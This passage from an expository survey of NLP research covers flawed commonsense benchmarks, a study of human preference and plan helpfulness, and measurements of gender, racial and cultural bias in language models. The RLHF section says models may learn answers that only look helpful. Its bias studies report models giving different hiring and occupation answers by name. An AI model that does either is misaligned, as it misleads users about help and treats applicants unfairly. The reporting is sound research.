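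Defeasible NLI has no strict rule, because an update can strengthen one atom without affecting another. Srikanth and Rudinger instead identified the most important atom in each item and grouped items that had the same one. This let them test whether a model was consistently right or wrong about the same fact in different contexts.

### Doubtful answers and badly written questions

Everything so far assumes that the official answers are right. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) checked this for 250 questions from two popular benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. The team collected 5,000 ratings on the five-point likelihood scale from the 2017 work. Each person rated only one answer to a question, without comparing it with the others.

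In 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating wasn't the official one. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the official answer was not "proud". All three are reasonable, so getting this question wrong doesn't show that a model lacks common sense.

When other annotators saw all the options together, their majority vote agreed with the official answer on about 71% of the flagged questions. A mismatch is therefore a reason to inspect a question but doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. Some mismatches will be noise, because each answer received only five ratings. But when the researchers read the flagged questions, they found far more ambiguity and poorly fitting options than in a comparison group. GPT-4 scored 54% on the flagged Social IQa questions and 90%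 on the rest. The annotators all lived in the United States, which matters because the subject varies between cultures.

Collecting ratings like these for a whole benchmark is expensive. In February 2026, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to look for three kinds of flaw in 12 benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 questions from each:

- **Contamination:** the question appears online, where a model could have met it in training.
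- **Shortcuts:** models can answer from the options alone, and the question they infer is not the real one.
- **Writing errors:** the question breaks one or more of 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one right answer.

The researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA online and shortcuts in a little over a fifth of Social IQa. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two writing rules. The definition of a shortcut builds on the 2024 finding about inferred questions. Excluding questions that the models had correctly reconstructed lowered the apparent rate of shortcuts on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%.

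Writing errors seem to matter most. When the researchers removed questions with contamination or shortcuts, the ranking of ten models didn't change. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

The best automatic judges agreed with people on about 82% of decisions about shortcuts and writing errors, but only 71% of those about contamination, where they missed many copies that people found. Repairing a test can also introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has a question about the change in an element's atomic number. The right answer is "zero", but one of the wrong options, written by a language model, is "does not change", which means the same thing.

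### Current scores and what they predict

The BenchMarker audit also shows roughly how recent models do on commonsense questions. These are average percentages for ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Benchmark | Questions with two or more writing errors | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77 | 89 |
| Social IQa | 79 | 97 |
| PIQA (physical situations) | 90 | 93 |
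| TruthfulQA | 77 | 93 |
| HellaSwag | 78 | none |

The models have little left to gain on the better-written questions. The averages include some small and older models, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. The badly written questions may also be harder in other ways, so bad writing may not explain all the remaining errors. Still, a gain of a few points on Social IQa might now reflect how well a model guesses the intended answer more than its social understanding.

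*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 23 models' scores on four commonsense benchmarks predicted their performance on eight other tasks that also require unstated knowledge. Benchmark scores best predicted how well models tracked false beliefs and physical changes in a story. They were poor predictors of how well models recognized emotions and sarcasm. After the researchers accounted for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of test, none of the individual correlations remained statistically significant.

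Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted performance on the other tasks no better than the originals did, although a repaired benchmark can still give a fairer score on its own subject. Some of the tasks had fewer than 100 items. The models were open, had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

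### When people prefer the less helpful answer

Developers also judge models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Relying on these preferences makes sense if people can tell which answers will help them.

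In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 126 users and 300 math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Users said which plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it. The study collected 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons.

Different people used the two plans, so a plan could look good just because a skilled person had received it. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance of a correct answer as

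1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − d)))

where s is the user's skill, d is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the chance depends on skill. They also modeled the time that users took over correct answers. The more helpful plan was the one with the lower difficulty.

Users preferred the more helpful plan 52% of the time in math and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. Six reward models scored between 51% and 60%, and GPT-4o scored 59% in math and 56% in trivia. Individual taste didn't explain why users' preferences predicted helpfulness so poorly, because users were about as fast and accurate with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen.

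People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia questions, plans that repeated words from the question. Some flaws appeared only when someone followed the steps. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, most users preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit". Several of them searched for that and reached the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help. A plainer plan that asked for his "major films" worked every time.

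If this holds more widely, RLHF partly trains models to produce answers that look helpful. Balepur and colleagues want developers to use evidence of which answers help people succeed, as well as which ones people like. Checking plans for correctness wouldn't be enough, because most of the failures the researchers examined came from people or models carrying out a valid step badly.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because each plan had only about seven attempts. The labels for which plan helped more must therefore contain errors, which would pull any predictor's score toward 50%. Math and trivia questions also have answers that a researcher can check. It is much harder to tell whether an answer helped when the user wanted advice or writing, and the user's opinion may be some of the best evidence available.

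## Measuring social and cultural bias in language systems

Some of the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote for SNLI express stereotypes as well as giving away their labels. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for these stereotypes a year before the hypothesis-only study. The workers saw only a photo's caption, and one of the sentences they wrote had to be something that might be true of the photo. For a caption about Muslim worshipers marching toward Mecca, one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as that sentence.

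The researchers measured how common such associations were using PMI, the score Rudinger had used to link events in scripts. They paired words in the captions with words in the workers' sentences. Among the "might be true" sentences, captions about women were associated with "gossip" and "husbands", and those about men with "engineers". Gender stereotypes looked strongest in this group, perhaps because workers who have to go beyond the caption without contradicting it fall back on what seems typical.

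Racial stereotypes were less visible, but the data may have had too few examples to reveal them. Workers also often wrote false sentences by swapping one ethnicity for another, so the words most associated with one group were often the names of other groups. The study examined only the data, not whether a trained system acts on such associations.

### The Winogender schemas

Rudinger's script programs used coreference resolution to follow one person through a story. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test coreference systems for gender bias using Winogender schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Two of the sentences begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though". "She" is the paramedic if the sentence ends "she knew it was too late", and the passenger if it ends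 "she was already dead". Changing "she" to "he" doesn't change who is meant, so a system that changes its answer is reacting to gender.

They wrote two such templates for each of 60 occupations. Each template had two versions of the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns (she, he, they), which gives 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. Ten people judged each sentence, and 94.9% of the 7,200 answers were the intended ones. The majority agreed with the researchers on 718 sentences, and both exceptions used "they".

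The team tested three publicly available systems, one of each main type at the time:

| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-female pairs with different answers | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| "He" linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
| "She" linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| "They" linked to the occupation | 1% | 50% | 36% |
| Correlation with women's share of the occupation | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

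The neural system's 13% makes it look better than it was. The occupation is the right answer in only half the sentences, but this system chose it for most male and female pronouns. A system that always chose the occupation would show no gender difference and still get half the answers wrong.

For the last row, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a system linked male pronouns to each occupation from the rate for female pronouns, then compared the differences with US employment statistics. The systems directly used a list of how often nouns appear as male or female in web news, and the differences correlated more strongly with that list (0.87, 0.46 and 0.35).

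The word "manager" shows how text data and then language systems can each amplify a gender imbalance. Women held 38.5% of US management jobs, but only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in the news list were female, and none of the three systems ever linked a female pronoun to "manager". A system has to pick one answer each time, so when its data strongly favor one answer, it can pick that answer every time.

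Rudinger and colleagues warned that the schemas can demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. A system might pass all 720 sentences and still show bias with other occupations, wording or stereotypes. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues independently published a similar test, WinoBias, in the same year. They also showed that adding gender-swapped training examples reduced the bias that WinoBias measured.

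### Repairs to the test

Researchers translated the popular Winogender schemas and adapted them to other tasks. *WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) later found several faults in them. Of the 120 templates, 89 used a subject pronoun such as "he", 27 used a possessive such as "his", and only four used an object pronoun such as "him". The two sentences in each pair were supposed to be identical up to the pronoun, but some weren't. 17% of the templates also needed rewording to work with "they", since "he was" becomes "they were".

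Their replacement, WinoPron, has 120 templates for each of the three forms and adds the newer pronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences (360 templates × 4 pronoun sets). Scores fell by 10 points on average across nine models. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a general language model, dropped from 97.5 to 88.8, and LingMess, a specialized coreference system, dropped from 85.5 to 64.4. The added material probably explains part of the drop, because every model had trouble with object pronouns and LingMess almost always failed on "xe".

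Gautam and colleagues also used a stricter measure of bias, counting a failure as bias only if the model could solve the same pair of sentences with another pronoun. This rules out sentences the model couldn't understand. By this measure, a model's bias often depended on the form of the pronoun. One version of SpanBERT linked "them" to managers too often and "their" too rarely. A single score for "manager" would hide this difference, and the original scores came mostly from subject pronouns.

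The main 2018 finding still holds, because each male-female pair differed only in the pronoun. The results for one occupation are less reliable evidence of a general attitude to women or men in that job. Rudinger commented on the WinoPron paper and later reviewed Gautam's dissertation. She had also worked on one of the gaps in 2022, when she and Baumler published the WinoNB schemas, which test whether a system can recognize that "they" refers to one person. Systems tended to read it as plural.

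### Stereotypes nobody listed in advance

Winogender can only find stereotypes that its writers thought of. Rudinger has worked on several broader methods, with mixed success. In 2019 she helped extend a test of word associations to sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a vector. The results were inconsistent enough that the researchers doubted whether the test's assumptions held for sentences.

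With Yang Trista Cao, Anna Sotnikova, Daumé and Linda Zou, Rudinger used a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by agency, beliefs and communion. They asked people in the United States which traits they associated with different groups, and compared the answers with the associations in English language models. A later study by the same group and Zhao, covering English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, found that stereotypes expressed in one language could appear in a model's behavior in another. Of the three models studied, GPT-3.5 showed the most leakage, and Hindi was the most affected language.

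SODAPOP, a 2023 method by An, Rudinger and others, puts different first names into questions from Social IQa, generates many wrong answers and records which words make the model choose a wrong answer for which names. Researchers don't have to specify the stereotypes beforehand. The team found that models still had stereotyped associations between names and words after standard treatments meant to remove bias.

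### Changing only the name

SODAPOP is a name-substitution experiment, in which only a person's name changes, and An's dissertation uses the same approach. Social scientists ran such experiments first, by sending employers applications that differed in whether the name sounded Black or White. The design is persuasive when the right answer shouldn't depend on the name, as in a question about how Alice feels after an argument, but it wouldn't work for "What year was Adam Smith born?", because the answer depends on who is named.

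However, names differ in more than the demographic groups they suggest. Language models split text into pieces called tokens. Common names usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split, and in the United States the names that stay whole are more often White and male. If a model responds differently to Nancy and Nichelle, the reason could be the race each name suggests, the number of tokens or how often each name appeared in the training data. Some names also recall a famous person. In 2020 Rudinger, Vered Shwartz and Oyvind Tafjord found that models continued "Donald is a" quite differently from the same phrase with other names, and often more negatively.

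In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate these causes using SODAPOP and 686 names. For each name, they measured how often BERT chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the question contained "Nichelle", for example, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". They repeated this for many words to get a list of rates for each name, then tested whether a simple method could use the lists to tell which of two groups a name belonged to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

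Among women's names that BERT keeps whole, the method separated Black names from White names perfectly, so the number of pieces can't fully explain the difference. The method could also separate names from the same demographic group if BERT split them into different numbers of pieces. Demographic group and number of pieces both matter, then, though their effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers grouped the names by race, gender and number of pieces but not by frequency, so rarity may account for some of the apparent effect of splitting. Near-perfect separation shows only that the differences are consistent, and they could still be small.

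An and Rudinger next retrained BERT on a version of the Social IQa data 16 times as large, with names spread evenly across the groups. This barely helped, which suggests that the model had picked up most of its bias during its original training on general text.

### Hiring emails

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) applied name substitution to hiring decisions in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They asked a model to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application, without specifying the outcome, so the model had to choose one. They combined four descriptions of the applicant's qualifications, five wordings of the request and 41 job settings into 820 prompts, and inserted 300 first names into them. A separate classifier, which never saw the names, sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

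These are the percentages accepted for the seven job settings that they tried on all five models:

| Names | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 52.6 | 49.7 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| White men | 54.9 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 25.1 |
| Black women | 55.4 | 51.0 | 33.2 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| Black men | 53.9 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 25.3 |
| Hispanic women | 55.0 | 49.3 | 32.7 | 26.5 | 28.2 |
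| Hispanic men | 52.8 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 24.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, and An and colleagues noted that small disadvantages can add up over several stages of hiring. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models. According to the paper's abstract, White men were the most accepted group in aggregate, but in this table they did not have the highest rate in any model, and Black women had the highest rate in three.

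The pattern also changed with the prompt. When Mistral had no information about qualifications, it accepted 77.3% of White women and 76.5% of White men. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.9% of the women and 52.8% of the men, a gap of almost ten points in favor of men. An employer who found no bias with one prompt therefore couldn't assume the same of another. The prompts isolate the effect of the name, but employers are unlikely to make hiring decisions from only a first name and a phrase about qualifications, and the results don't show how large the effect would be with a full résumé.

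### Gender inside the model

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for the source of such behavior in the vectors that a model computes for names. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and found the direction g along which the vectors in each pair differed most. The femininity of a name is then

femininity(name) = n · g

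where n is the name's vector and the dot stands for the dot product. They applied this to 470 names in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The scores followed the real share of women among people with each name.

The scores also changed with context. Mentioning that a person was a nurse made the name's vector more feminine, and mentioning that the person was a comedian made it more masculine. The scores changed most for names that both women and men use.

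To test the opposite influence, the researchers removed the gendered words from real biographies, inserted each name in turn and asked the models for the person's occupation. For one dietitian's biography, Llama's answer was "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. Across all the dietitian biographies, Llama's accuracy rose with the share of people with that name who are women (a correlation of 0.68), while for pastors it fell (−0.55).

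For each occupation, An and colleagues compared the bias in the answers with an internal measure, the link between a name's femininity and the probability of that occupation. The two had a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The internal measure missed some biased occupations, including nurse, and wrongly flagged others, including physician. It is useful for forming hypotheses about a model, but it doesn't explain the bias fully enough to replace testing the model on millions of prompts.

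### Admissions decisions that favored poorer applicants

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to favor a disadvantaged group in college admissions. The researchers generated 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances were related roughly as they are in real US data. Four open models, Qwen2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, decided whether to admit them to 60 real colleges.

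Llama rejected almost every applicant. The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of admission double, so a one-in-five chance (odds of 1 to 4) becomes a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2). Moving up one step on a five-step scale of academic and extracurricular performance multiplied the odds by 2.45 to 3.83. Qualifying for an application fee waiver, a sign of low income, multiplied them by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt didn't give the college's exact acceptance rate. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect. Applicants from richer areas and private schools had only a slight advantage by comparison.

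The hiring prompts suggested a person's background only through a name, while these profiles stated it explicitly. American guidance on "holistic" admissions recommends that colleges consider an applicant's circumstances, and the models may have learned this from text about admissions. But they also rejected strong applicants for lacking any hardship, which the guidance doesn't recommend. A model's bias in one kind of decision therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

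In a second round, the models had to justify each decision. According to the abstract, the preference for poorer applicants was stronger in this round, and the models did reverse many rejections of such applicants. However, the odds ratios for fee waivers and first-generation status generally became smaller. The models still cited first-generation status in about two thirds of the explanations analyzed. Nghiem and colleagues caution that a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

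The models in the hiring, gender and admissions studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The same methods can be used on the much stronger models of late 2026, but the percentages may be different.

### Common sense in Ghana and the United States

A system can also be biased about what counts as common sense. Some common sense is universal, but some depends on where one lives, such as whether to eat rice with a fork or chopsticks. Palta and Rudinger built FORK, a small 2023 test about food customs, around this difference. The systems they tested did well on questions about American customs and poorly on the others.

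Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, built a larger test by involving both populations at every stage. Its name, AMAMMERE, comes from the Akan word for culture. They recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers and proceeded as follows:

1. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from three commonsense benchmarks whose official answers Ghanaians would probably reject. The team wrote a Ghanaian, an American and a neutral version of each, and later added 25 questions based on the volunteers' comments.
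2. Volunteers wrote right and wrong answers for their own country's version.
3. Volunteers rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers kept a high-rated and a low-rated answer from each country, choosing ones that contrasted.
4. Volunteers picked the best of the four answers. The researchers kept a question only if at least three quarters of each group agreed and their choice matched the earlier ratings.

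This left 175 questions in three versions each, or 525 items. For one question, about where to save coins, the American answer is a piggy bank and the Ghanaian answer is a susu box.

The best model, Llama 3 70B, chose the American answer to 69% of the neutral questions and the Ghanaian answer to 23%. When given only the answers, it chose each country's about 42% of the time, so the way the answers were written doesn't explain the difference. Neither answer to a neutral question is wrong, so the result shows which country the model defaults to when the question doesn't mention one.

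Naming or hinting at a country helped, but not equally for the two countries. The model gave the expected answer to 77% of the American versions and 60% of the Ghanaian ones. It did better, at 88%, when it only had to tell a right Ghanaian answer from a wrong one. It therefore seems that the model could identify many Ghanaian customs but still chose American ones when both were available. One question asked how Kojo could make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, more magical for his family. Five of seven models chose a decorated tree and house over food, drinks and games.

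The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since Acquaye chose these for likely disagreement. The volunteers were also mostly young, and a majority view within Ghana can hide differences between its ethnic groups.

### Debate as a remedy

The CAREER award's aims include adapting language technology to more cultures, and one possible method is to let models with different training correct each other. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model classifies whether the characters' behavior follows local custom, breaks it or does neither. In the basic version, two models answer separately, comment on each other's answers and then answer again. If they still disagree, a third model chooses the final answer based on their exchange.

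The researchers paired seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for debate in all 21 combinations, with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge. In 20 of the 21 pairings, the final answers were more accurate than the single models' answers. Llama 3 scored 63.7% alone and the smaller Gemma 2 scored 68.9%, but together they reached 79.7%. Ki and colleagues also divided each cultural group's accuracy by that of the group with the highest accuracy, and debate brought these ratios closest to 1.

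The large Gemma 2 scored 79.2% by itself, and only two pairings of small models matched it in the basic version. Because Gemma 2 also judged the small models' disagreements, those two results don't show that a pair of small models can replace a large one. But the small models' second answers were usually better than their first, even before the judge was involved.

Giving the models the relevant custom as a written rule had a larger effect than the debates. The rule alone raised the small Gemma 2 from 50.7% to 68.9%. All the models in the debates had been given this rule, so the debates mostly tested whether models could apply a custom they had just read. Someone asking for advice about an unfamiliar country usually wouldn't know the rule to supply.
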